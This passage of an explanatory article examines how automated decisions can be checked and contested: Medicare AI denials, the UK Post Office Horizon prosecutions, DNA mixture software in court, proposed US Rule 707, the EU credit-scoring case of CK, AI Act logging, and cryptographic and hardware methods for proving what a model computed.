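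In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. The trial compared its results with those of specialists at a reading centre, who graded more detailed images of the same patients' eyes. The program detected the disease in about 87% of the patients the specialists judged to have it, and cleared about 90% of the others. These figures measure agreement with the specialists, so their reliability depends on how accurate the specialists' grading was.

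Experts can disagree a lot. In a 2015 study by Joann Elmore and colleagues, 115 US pathologists each diagnosed breast biopsies from 60 cases. Their diagnoses matched those of a panel of three experienced pathologists 75% of the time. The figure was 96% for invasive cancer but 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancer. The three panel members had agreed unanimously on only 75% of the cases before discussing them.

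Disputed cases over nursing care probably resemble atypia more than invasive cancer. Hardly anyone would send a patient home the day after she breaks a hip, so the arguments are about the last week or two of a stay, when the case for staying is weakest. The pathologists all saw the same slide, but physicians who review a denial a year later have only the records, and they may not all trust the same therapist's notes.

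Even fairly reliable reviewers can produce a misleading total. Suppose 5% of denials are wrong, and reviewers recognize 90% of the wrong ones but also condemn 10% of the right ones. They would then report

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14%,

almost three times the true figure. Most of their "errors" would be correct denials, simply because there are so many more of those.

Using several reviewers for each case helps, if they don't all make the same mistakes. Hiding nH Predict's estimate and what happened to the patient afterwards from them also helps. A physician who knows that Clemens had a brain bleed would find it hard to judge the decision to send her home using only what anyone knew that day.

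### Rules on who decides

Nobody can write down the right answer for each patient, so regulators mostly set rules for how insurers decide. Under Medicare rules that took effect in 2024, a Medicare Advantage insurer must decide medical necessity from the individual patient's history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or another suitable professional must review the case before the insurer denies care as medically unnecessary. Under Medicare's February 2024 guidance, insurers may use tools like nH Predict to predict a patient's length of stay, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone.

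A California law in force since January 2025 goes further. It bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make those decisions. The tools also may not base their output solely on data about groups of patients. The law would probably not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage.

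Medicare is also testing AI in its traditional public plan, which has required little advance approval. Potter puts the number of approval requests in 2023 at fewer than 400,000, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. The trial, called WISeR, began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run through 2031. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee operations. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request. But Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a financial reason to refuse, much like the one the plaintiffs attribute to UnitedHealth. Medicare adjusts the payments for quality, which should weaken this incentive, though how much depends on whether the quality measures detect wrongful refusals that nobody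 appeals.

It is much easier to check whether an insurer followed a procedure than whether a patient needed another week of therapy. Software could guarantee that no denial goes out without a physician's signature, but the signature may not show that the physician assessed the case. In a separate lawsuit, patients insured by Cigna allege that its doctors used a system called PxDx to deny claims in batches, at a rate of about one a second according to Potter. Each denial could still have carried a physician's signature. A log of how long each physician had the patient's file open would be better evidence of an individual assessment, although a physician can spend 20 minutes on a file and still get it wrong.

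## Computer output as evidence in court

Jurors can rarely check a computer-generated number used as evidence against a defendant the way a physician reviewing a denied insurance claim can check the decision against the patient's notes. If nobody can prove whether the number is right, the verdict may depend on which side has the burden of proof on that question.

### The Post Office's accounting system

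In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches. If Horizon calculated that a branch should hold £30,000 and the subpostmaster counted £25,000, the Post Office treated the difference as a real loss, demanded the money and often prosecuted. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of these cases.

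Some of the money that Horizon showed as missing had never existed. In October 2015 a subpostmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen didn't change, so she pressed "enter" several more times, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. According to her accounts she had received £32,000, so £24,000 seemed to be missing. An engineer could have ruled out this bug by proving that no delivery ever enters the accounts twice, much as the airline could prove that nobody receives the same refund twice, but no court required evidence of that kind.

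Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its output. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended abolishing this requirement. It considered the requirement burdensome and of little benefit, because most computer errors were either obvious or came from mistakes in the data that people entered. Parliament repealed the requirement, and the courts applied to computers an older presumption that mechanical instruments were working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

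A defendant can rebut this presumption with some evidence of a fault, and the prosecution then has to prove that the computer was reliable. But a subpostmaster saw only the screen and the printed totals. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the bug reports and the records of changes to the software.

Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, repeatedly phoned the Post Office's helpline about shortfalls he couldn't explain. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He couldn't afford a lawyer, and in 2007 the judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly and the losses were real. Castleton also had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

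Seema Misra's lawyers and expert asked for records of Horizon's errors several times before her trial in October 2010. Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a bug that had put the accounts of dozens of branches out of balance. Their notes warned that it could affect court cases in which subpostmasters were challenging Horizon, but nobody told Misra's lawyers about the bug. A jury convicted her of stealing about £75,000, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

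The Law Commission was right that computers are usually correct, but that is weak evidence in a case like Misra's. Suppose 12,000 branches close their accounts every month for 15 years, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account out of 10,000. That makes 216 false shortfalls. An account picked at random would be free of them 99.99% of the time, but prosecutors don't pick accounts at random. They look at the ones with shortfalls. If thieves caused another 500, then

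216 / (216 + 500) ≈ 30%

of all the shortfalls would be false. These figures are invented, but the same calculation applies to any system that is very reliable overall and comes to court only when something seems to have gone wrong.

### The records behind the accounts

Better evidence was available in Fujitsu's archive of what happened at each branch's counter. The Post Office could order extracts, known as ARQ data, but its contract limited how many it could order each year without paying extra. In many cases its investigators never ordered the data for the period in question, and in others they ordered it but the defence did not receive all of it. The extract from Dalmellington would have shown four deliveries of £8,000 within moments of each other, which anyone could have compared with the single pouch that arrived.

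The archive could also be misleading, because Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely. The Post Office denied this for years, but Richard Roll, who had worked for Fujitsu, testified that he and his colleagues had done it regularly. In the older version of Horizon, a transaction that Fujitsu inserted could look as if the subpostmaster had made it, and the archive would then preserve that error. For years, Fujitsu's logs of its own staff's access showed when someone had signed in but not what they had changed.

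Roll gave his evidence in a case that Alan Bates and 554 others, most of them subpostmasters, brought against the Post Office. Mr Justice Fraser gave judgment on Horizon in December 2019. The two sides' experts had agreed that between 12 and 29 separate bugs had probably left lasting errors in branch accounts. Fraser found that the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was not remotely robust. The second was somewhat better but still did not deserve the confidence people placed in it. With both versions, there was a material risk that Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. The version introduced in 2017 was much more reliable. Fraser rejected the Post Office's insistence that all was well, and he also found that Fujitsu could insert, change or delete transactions without a subpostmaster's knowledge.

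The trial dealt with Horizon in general, so Fraser did not work out which of the claimants' shortfalls were false. Often nobody could have done so by then. But a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a material risk that the loss never happened is enough to create such doubt. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. The court said the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof, leaving defendants to show that no money was missing. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute, without examining each case. Ministers accepted that this would clear some people who were guilty.

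In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether and how to change the presumption, which was still law when the ministry stopped taking responses that April. One difficulty is deciding which evidence a new rule should cover. The ministry did not want prosecutors to have to prove the reliability of every text message, digital photograph and breath-test reading, so it proposed to exclude those and focus on evidence that software generates.

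In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall suggested a solution that depends less on definitions. Anyone relying on a computer system would first have to disclose the records that a well-run system should already have, such as its list of known bugs, its change history and the results of any security audits. They would have to prove that no fault had affected the evidence only if those records were missing or showed a problem. This would require little extra work for a well-documented breathalyser. In Misra's case, disclosure would have revealed the bug that Fujitsu and the Post Office had just discussed.

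### DNA from several people at once

Horizon's totals could be right or wrong, since a branch either received £8,000 or it didn't. Programs that interpret mixed DNA samples produce a number that no comparable fact makes right or wrong.

If three people have touched the handle of a gun, a swab picks up DNA from all of them, and an analyst may be unable to separate it. Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix instead calculate how much the measurements support the view that a suspect's DNA is in the mixture. They report a likelihood ratio:

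P(evidence | suspect contributed) / P(evidence | suspect did not contribute)

A ratio of one million means that the measurements are a million times more probable if the suspect contributed. It does not mean that the odds are a million to one that he did. Those odds also depend on how likely he was to be a contributor before anyone looked at the DNA:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

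Suppose the only other evidence is that the contributor lives in a town of 100,001 people, so the prior odds for any one of them are 1 to 100,000. With a ratio of one million, the posterior odds are

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10,

or 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. If other evidence had already narrowed the field to 11 people, the prior odds would be 1 to 10 and the posterior odds 100,000 to 1. The program supplies the ratio, and the jury has to get the rest from the other evidence. Even certainty that the suspect had touched the gun would not show that he fired it.

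### How the model affects the ratio

Forensic laboratories examine about 20 places on the genome. At each place, a person has two copies of a stretch of DNA, one from each parent, and the copies come in numbered variants. When a sample is tiny, the laboratory may fail to detect some of a person's variants, so a program that interprets the results needs a model of how often that happens.

A simplified case with a single contributor shows how much this matters. Suppose the suspect has variants 12 and 14, and the laboratory detects only a 12. If the suspect left the sample, the 14 must have gone undetected. Let d be the probability that this happens to any one copy, and suppose that a tenth of all copies in the population are 12s. Then

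P(only 12 | suspect) = d(1 − d)
P(only 12 | someone else) = 0.01 × (1 − d²) + 0.18 × d(1 − d)

The two terms on the second line cover people with two copies of variant 12, who make up 1% of the population, and people with one copy, who make up 18%. If d is 0.5, the ratio is 0.25/0.0525, or about 4.8, which counts against the suspect. If d is 0.01, the same measurement gives a ratio of about 0.84, which counts slightly in his favour.

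Programs multiply the ratios from all the places they examine, so small differences compound. A modelling choice that doubled the ratio at each of 20 places would multiply the result by 2²⁰, or more than a million. Real programs estimate quantities like d from the strength of the signal instead of assuming a value, but someone still has to choose how to estimate them. For a mixture, someone also has to decide how many people contributed, which is often unclear.

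These choices mattered in *People v. Hillary*. In 2011 someone killed Garrett Phillips, a 12-year-old boy in Potsdam, New York, and prosecutors later charged Nick Hillary, who had dated the boy's mother. The laboratory had found a trace of mixed DNA under one of the boy's fingernails. TrueAllele's result was inconclusive. Prosecutors then turned to STRmix, whose result supported the view that Hillary had contributed to the mixture.

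Both programs may have carried out their own methods without a bug, and if so, a formal proof of that would not have resolved their disagreement. The judge did not decide which program was right. In August 2016 he excluded the STRmix result because the New York laboratory that had tested the sample had not validated the program for its own work. He acquitted Hillary a month later.

### Access to the source code

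Corey Pickett, charged with murder in New Jersey, wanted his experts to examine the source code of TrueAllele, which had linked him to a gun and a ski mask. Cybergenetics, the company that sells it, considered the code a trade secret. It offered to let an expert read the code under supervision and take handwritten notes, with a liability of $1 million if anything leaked. The company also argued that reading the code was pointless because, at ten lines an hour, a reviewer would need eight and a half years of full-time work to get through its roughly 170,000 lines.

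In *State v. Pickett*, a state appeals court ruled in February 2021 that Pickett's experts were entitled to a program's code and the records of its testing, changes and bugs, under an order to keep them confidential. The court reasoned that Pickett could not properly challenge the program's reliability without them.

Code can reveal things that published descriptions and test results leave out. In 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge in Manhattan, ordered New York City's crime laboratory to hand over the code of its own DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. Nathaniel Adams, an expert for the defence, found that in certain cases the program dropped some of the data from its calculations without any notice to the user. Finding a problem like this doesn't require reading every line, and a current AI model could search 170,000 lines in far less than eight years. If the method were written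 down precisely enough, someone could also prove that the code implements it.

Verifying a DNA-analysis program's code cannot show whether its method suits a faint mixture from four people, two of them brothers. That requires validation, in which laboratories make mixtures from volunteers' DNA and test how well the program identifies the contributors. In September 2016, President Obama's council of science advisers found that studies had established the reliability of such programs only for mixtures from no more than three people, in which the person in question had supplied at least 20% of the DNA.

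Even with volunteers, nobody can look up the correct ratio, because it depends on the model's probabilities and isn't a property of the sample. But a laboratory can check whether a program's ratios are too high in general. If the model is right, the average ratio for people who did *not* contribute to a mixture is at most 1, so no more than one in 1,000 of them can get a ratio of 1,000 or higher. A laboratory that compares its mixtures with the profiles of 100,000 such people should therefore expect at most about 100 ratios that high. If it gets 2,000, the program's ratios are too high. Passing this test would show only that the program's ratios tend not to overstate the evidence on samples like the ones tested, not that the ratio in *Hillary* was right.

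### A proposed rule for machine evidence

US federal courts already have a reliability test for expert testimony. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. An expert who relies on a DNA program has to meet this test.

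A party might avoid Rule 702's four conditions by not calling an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a facial recognition match presented to the jury by someone who "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the evidence rules and includes Caproni. The committee proposed a new Rule 707. Under the version published in August 2025, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet the same four conditions if Rule 702 would cover the same conclusion from a human witness. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

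The committee approved publication by eight votes to one, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. It then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the papers for its May meeting (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

Critics from opposite ends of the legal profession wanted the committee to stop work on proposed Rule 707. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market group, wanted to keep unreliable AI evidence from juries but thought the rule would let in more of it, and its *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) calls for the rule's rejection. One worry is that a rule on how to admit AI output without an expert would encourage people to try. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows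 this". Roth seems right, since a rule that adds conditions can hardly make such evidence easier to admit than having no clear conditions, though it could still make lawyers more willing to offer it.

The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers also asked for a pause, citing the pace of technological change and the effect on decisions about life and liberty (NACDL, 2026). According to Furman, however, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association argued that courts already receive AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases, and need a rule now.

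Most of those who commented disliked the phrase "machine-generated". WLF (2026) observes in its letter to the committee that, read literally, the phrase covers a computer printout. Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. Others objected to borrowing from Rule 702 at all. Testimony for the January 15 hearing (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026) urged the committee to write standards for machines instead of making judges translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses". The drawback, as Furman's report notes, is that the same AI output would then face different rules depending on whether it was accompanied by an expert.

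### The revised draft

By May 2026 the committee preferred a new draft that covers "artificial intelligence" rather than machines in general and requires notice to the other side before trial. The party offering the evidence would normally have to have an expert explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

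Under the draft's explanatory note, a judge should usually exclude the output of systems that nobody can explain, which include most large neural networks, unless an expert can describe how the system was trained and show, for example through validation studies, that it is seldom wrong. This standard would be sensible for a system that reads number plates, because anyone can look at the plate afterwards. It would be harder to apply to a DNA program, because measuring an error rate requires knowing the right answers.

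The note also suggests that judges consider whether tests of the system resembled the case at hand, which was the problem with STRmix in *Hillary*, and whether independent evaluators and the other side can get access to it, which was the dispute in *Pickett*. It suggests they also find out which records the system keeps, which it deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output. Horizon's archive would have been much more useful to defendants if a judge had asked those questions in 2010.

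Yet the revised rule might not apply to any of these systems. It defines AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions", and Horizon mostly added up transactions. Prosecutors nearly always present DNA ratios through an expert, so Rule 702 already covers them. The narrower wording addresses the complaint about printouts, but it excludes cases in which a bug in an ordinary program produces a false figure, like those that sent subpostmasters to prison.

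### The committee's retreat

The committee agreed that such a large revision would need another round of public comment, but decided not to start one until technology experts had examined the draft. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version could now take effect for more than three years. In June the committee's parent body also took no action on the rule, leaving it for further study along with a separate proposal on deepfakes (fake recordings or images made with AI).

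The experts met in Boston on October 15, 2026. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from a group that mostly represents corporate defendants, had described the meeting as a chance to decide whether either rule was necessary. They discussed deepfakes first. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI-made images to emerge. Devin Norder, a product manager at Meta, said that people already cannot tell the output of recent models from the real thing.

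Under the draft deepfake rule, Rule 901(c), a party who calls a recording fake must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If they do, the other side must show that the recording is more likely than not authentic. This prevents lawyers from challenging every video as fake, but like the British presumption about computers, it places the first burden on someone who may lack the records needed to meet it. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, has proposed a list of facts that could count as evidence of fakery, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps and the absence of the original file. Brinsa points out that most of these concern the file's history rather than what anyone can see or hear in it.

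The argument for waiting is that few courts have encountered the problem. The Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal judges in January 2026, and of the 931 who responded, 15 had seen someone challenge a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. Challenges are an imperfect measure, however, because fabricated evidence can go unchallenged, just as wrongful insurance denials can go unappealed. In one Texas case, someone was indicted in federal court on the basis of audiovisual material that an informant had fabricated, though nobody has established that the informant used AI. The prosecution later dropped the case without giving a reason on the docket. The committee learned of it because one judge mentioned it in the survey.

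Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the rulemaking project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators and how to define AI. Until they adopt a rule, a prosecutor can try to present a facial recognition match through the technician who ran the search. The defence can object, but it is unclear whether the judge has to apply the reliability test used for human experts.

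## A refused phone contract and the records that could explain it

The Horizon cases eventually reached judges who could order the Post Office to hand over its records. Most automated decisions involve too little money for anyone to go to court, but a woman in Austria, whom the courts call CK, spent years in litigation over a phone contract worth €10 a month.

A mobile phone operator refused CK a contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, the company told her it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. It also sent her a score, which was very good.

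In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this explanation was inadequate. The company sent nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK challenged the city's decision, and the Vienna court hearing her case asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) exactly what the company had to tell her. The CJEU answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025).

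### The explanation she was owed

When a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, EU data protection law (the GDPR) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Strictly speaking, the phone operator made the decision and Dun & Bradstreet only supplied a score. But in a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court had held that a score counts as a decision if the business receiving it relies on it heavily.

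The CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show her which of her data the company used. Its main purpose is to let her contest the decision.

Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step. An invented example shows what might be. Suppose the score is

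2 × (years at current address) + 5 × (bills paid on time, out of the last four),

and the operator accepts anyone with at least 25 points. CK has lived at her address for four years and paid three of the four bills on time, so she gets 2 × 4 + 5 × 3 = 23 points. The court suggested that an explanation could tell her how far different data would have changed the result. In this case, she would have been accepted with four bills paid on time (28 points) or with one more year at her address (25 points). If the late bill was really the previous tenant's, she now knows what to dispute.

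With a formula this short, CK could have worked that out herself. A real scoring model may combine hundreds of factors, and the effect of one may depend on the others, so she would learn very little from the formula.

Such an explanation can also be true but useless. The company could mention only the extra year at her address, which is accurate but gives her no reason to check her bills. Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), warned the credit agencies' trade association in writing that explanations must address the individual's case and that a general description of the method would probably not be enough. It added that agencies could face fines.

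It is less clear whether people can find out how much each factor counted. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a consumer law blog post, concludes that they still have no direct right to these weights, because an agency that considers them a trade secret can send them to a regulator or court instead. But two months after the judgment, a regional court in Germany required a credit agency to explain which data affected a woman's score, how, and with what weight. The ruling, LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), holds that trade secrecy is no obstacle.

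### Checking that the explanation is true

The Vienna court had good reason to worry that an explanation could be clear, concise and false, since CK's very good score did not fit with the refusal. It appointed a university professor as its expert. He thought the company should disclose, among other things, the data it used about CK, the formula, the value it assigned to each item and the ranges within which different data would have received the same value (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022). Anyone could then put her data into the formula and see whether it produced her score.

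But a company could invent a formula that gives the right score for one person, so the expert also wanted a list of at least 100 other people's scores from around the same time. The company would have to document how the formula produced each score, or at least 25 that the court picked. It would also have to state who ordered each score and when, which would make it harder to invent scores that fit. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the computer system.

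Suppose the disclosed formula is not the real one and gives a different score for one person in ten. The chance that 25 randomly chosen cases all happen to match is

0.9²⁵ ≈ 7%.

With 100 cases, it is about 0.003%. This is a test rather than a proof, and a false formula that differed from the real one for only one person in 1,000 would probably pass. The test would still have been far stronger evidence than the company's word.

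The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It held that if the Vienna court confirms that the result the company sent CK differed from the one that led to her refusal, the company must explain why. If some of the information contains other people's data, or the company considers it a trade secret, the company must give it to the court or the data protection authority, which decides how much CK may see. Austrian law normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the CJEU ruled this incompatible with the GDPR.

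This arrangement allows verification without publishing the formula, but CK has to rely on officials to do it. It also works only if the company still has the records.

### Event logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats most AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the company that supplies the system to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 puts the same duty on the organization that uses the system. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

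The logging duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for credit scoring and most other uses that affect people's rights. Even then, they will not apply to systems already on the market unless someone significantly changes the design. A credit agency could launch a scoring system in November 2027 and run it for years without these duties. (Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.)

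The postponement does not cover Article 86, which has formally applied since August 2, 2026. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and the exemption for older systems seems to cover Article 86 too. Someone refused a contract today would probably have to rely on the GDPR, as CK did. The GDPR right covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so Article 86 might eventually help people refused by an employee who had looked at an AI's score.

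The Act also might not cover the system in CK's case. It excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and a formula that gives several items equal weight might be such a rule.

Suppose the Act does apply, and the log records that version 3.2 of the scoring model processed CK's file at 14:03 and returned 23 points. This would show that the company gave the operator a different score from the very good one it sent her, and an engineer could run version 3.2 again to see where the 23 came from.

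The Act doesn't clearly require even this much. For systems that identify people remotely, such as from camera footage, Article 12 lists what the log must contain, including the input data that led to a match. Other systems must log only events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring how the system works. A credit agency might argue that it can comply without storing each applicant's data, especially since data protection law discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary.

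Even a complete log would record "three bills out of four" without noting that the fourth bill was the previous tenant's. It would show that the model gave five points for each bill, but not why someone thought five was right. A log kept by the agency may also end when the agency delivers the score, so it wouldn't show what the phone operator did next.

An Austrian case was decided on that last gap in June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019 and could have used it to refuse him payment by invoice or in instalments. A lower court ordered the credit agency to explain the score. The Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned that order because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a specific automated decision about him, and the possibility of one was not enough.

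The best evidence of such a decision would normally be in the mail-order company's records. But the man did not ask the agency for his data until April 2021, two years after the lookup. If the company had deleted its logs after six months, as the AI Act would allow, they would have been gone for a year and a half by then. In CK's case, more than two years passed between the 2019 ruling and the expert's report. Six months is enough time for an engineer to investigate a malfunction but much too short for most legal disputes.

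The company that keeps the log may have a reason to change it. One safeguard uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing a single character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same hash. If every log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, anyone who alters an old entry has to alter all the later ones too. If the company publishes the latest hash each day, for example in a newspaper, it can't change earlier entries without someone noticing. It can still record a false entry in the first place, as happened with transactions in Horizon's archive.

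### Committing to a rule in advance

Dun & Bradstreet's main argument for withholding its formula was trade secrecy. A company can use cryptography to prove that it used a particular formula without revealing it. Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues proposed this for automated decisions in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They argue that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability, since most people can't read it and it doesn't show that the organization ran that code. They want an organization to prove that it applied the same rule to everyone and chose the rule before it saw the individual cases, which they call procedural regularity.

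The first part of their proposal is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The company publishes a number that reveals nothing about the rule but prevents the company from changing it later. In the example, the secret rule consists of the two weights, 2 and 5. The company does all its calculations modulo a very large prime number p, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by p. It also uses two public numbers, g and h, chosen so that nobody knows how to write one as a power of the other. To commit to the weights, it picks two random numbers, r₁ and r₂, and publishes

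C₁ = g² × h^r₁ and C₂ = g⁵ × h^r₂.

The random numbers are necessary because the weights are easy to guess. If the company published only g², anyone could try g¹, g² and g³ until one matched. With the random number included, C₁ could equally well contain any other weight, so publishing it doesn't reveal the weight. The company can't later claim that C₁ contains a 3, because it would need a different random number that produces the same C₁, and to find one it would have to work out how g and h are related.

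After refusing CK, the company can prove her score in three steps:

1. It tells her that the score is 23 and gives her one more number, R = 4r₁ + 3r₂.
2. She combines the published commitments using her own data, four years and three bills, by calculating C₁⁴ × C₂³. Since multiplying powers adds their exponents, this equals g^(4×2 + 3×5) × h^(4r₁ + 3r₂).
3. She calculates g²³ × h^R and checks that the two results are the same.

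If the company had used other weights to compute her score, the results would almost certainly differ. CK can do this check without trusting the company or knowing the weights, and in practice an app would do it for her.

She does learn, though, that four times the first weight plus three times the second is 23. Another applicant with one year at her address and four bills paid on time would have 22 points. If the two shared this information, they could solve the two equations and find that the weights are 2 and 5.

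### Proving a refusal without revealing the score

To avoid this, the company can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In this case the statement is that CK's score is below 25. She can already calculate C₁⁴ × C₂³, which is a sealed envelope containing her score. The company has to convince her that the number inside is between 0 and 24 without telling her which one it is. They repeat the following steps:

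1. The company makes 25 new commitments, one for each number from 0 to 24, shuffles them and sends them to CK.
2. CK tosses a coin.
3. If it lands heads, the company opens all 25 commitments, and she checks that they contain the numbers from 0 to 24.
4. If it lands tails, the company opens none of them. It points to the one that contains the same number as her score's envelope, and reveals the difference between the random numbers in the two. By dividing one commitment by the other, she can check that the hidden numbers are equal.

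If the coin lands heads, she sees a list that anyone could have made, and if it lands tails, she learns that her score matches one item on a shuffled list she can't read. She can't work out her score from either result, and she can't combine results from different rounds because the company makes a new list each time.

If her score were really 28, the company could not prepare a list that would pass both checks. An honest list would contain no match and fail on tails, while a list with a 28 slipped into it would fail on heads. The company could guess each coin toss and prepare for it, but the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

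Modern systems replace the coin tosses with a calculation that neither side can predict, so the company can publish a single proof that anyone can check. They can also handle much more complicated rules by breaking a program down into additions and multiplications. The applicant's data can go in a sealed envelope too, so a journalist could verify that the company applied one rule to 10,000 applicants without learning anything about any of them.

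Such a proof would have helped CK more than the expert's 100 comparisons because it would have covered her own score. The operator had apparently received a different result from the one she was given. If the operator had required a proof with every score it bought, the company could not have used one formula for the operator and described another to CK without contradicting its own commitment.

But the proof shows only that the company applied the committed rule to the committed data. If the late bill was the previous tenant's, the company committed to false data, but its proof is still valid. CK would have to use her separate GDPR rights to see her data and have them corrected. The rule could also be unfair. The Vienna court's expert gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of data that might go into such a score. A company can commit to a formula that deducts ten points from every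 woman.

A company could also prove that its formula ignores sex, since that property can be specified precisely. Kroll and colleagues suggest proving such properties where people can agree on them. But a formula that ignores sex might still deduct points for working part-time, which is more common among women, and no proof can determine whether that is fair.

The proof would not count as an explanation either. If CK can't be expected to understand a complex formula, the same is true of a proof about it. Companies have to show their trade secrets to a court or regulator anyway, so officials can look at the formula itself. Zero-knowledge proofs are most useful where there are too many decisions for officials to check, or where people don't trust the officials.

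### The cost of proving what a language model did

Proving that a two-factor credit score was calculated correctly takes a fraction of a second. A language model does billions of multiplications for every word it generates, and proving them correct takes far more computation than doing them.

The methods have improved quickly. In 2024, zkLLM could produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes on a graphics chip. In 2025, zkGPT took less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a model about a hundred times smaller. zkGPT's designers reported that this was more than 100 times faster than earlier general methods. If proving time grows in proportion to parameter count, zkLLM would need about 19 hours for a trillion-parameter model. That might be acceptable for a single court case, but it would be too slow for a phone shop with a customer waiting.

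These proofs also work with whole numbers, while models normally calculate with rounded decimals, so engineers convert the model first. The proof applies to the converted version, which can occasionally give a different answer from the original.

Secure hardware causes a much smaller slowdown. Some processors and graphics chips can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip then signs a statement identifying the program it ran. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), by Jianwei Zhu, Hang Yin and colleagues, found that this protection slowed typical language model queries by less than 7%.

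However, the signature is only as trustworthy as the chip. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys that let them forge these signed statements for Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, so it is a minor worry for someone renting a computer from a large cloud provider. But a credit agency that runs its own servers has that access, and it is also the party that might want to cheat.

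The third option is to run the model again and see whether it gives the same answer. But language models often give different answers to the same question, even at settings meant to remove all randomness. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a model the same question 1,000 times at such a setting and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). The main cause was that servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. A different order changes the rounding, as with ACAS Xu. The researchers rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, after which all 1,000 answers were identical. This version took about 60% longer in their test.

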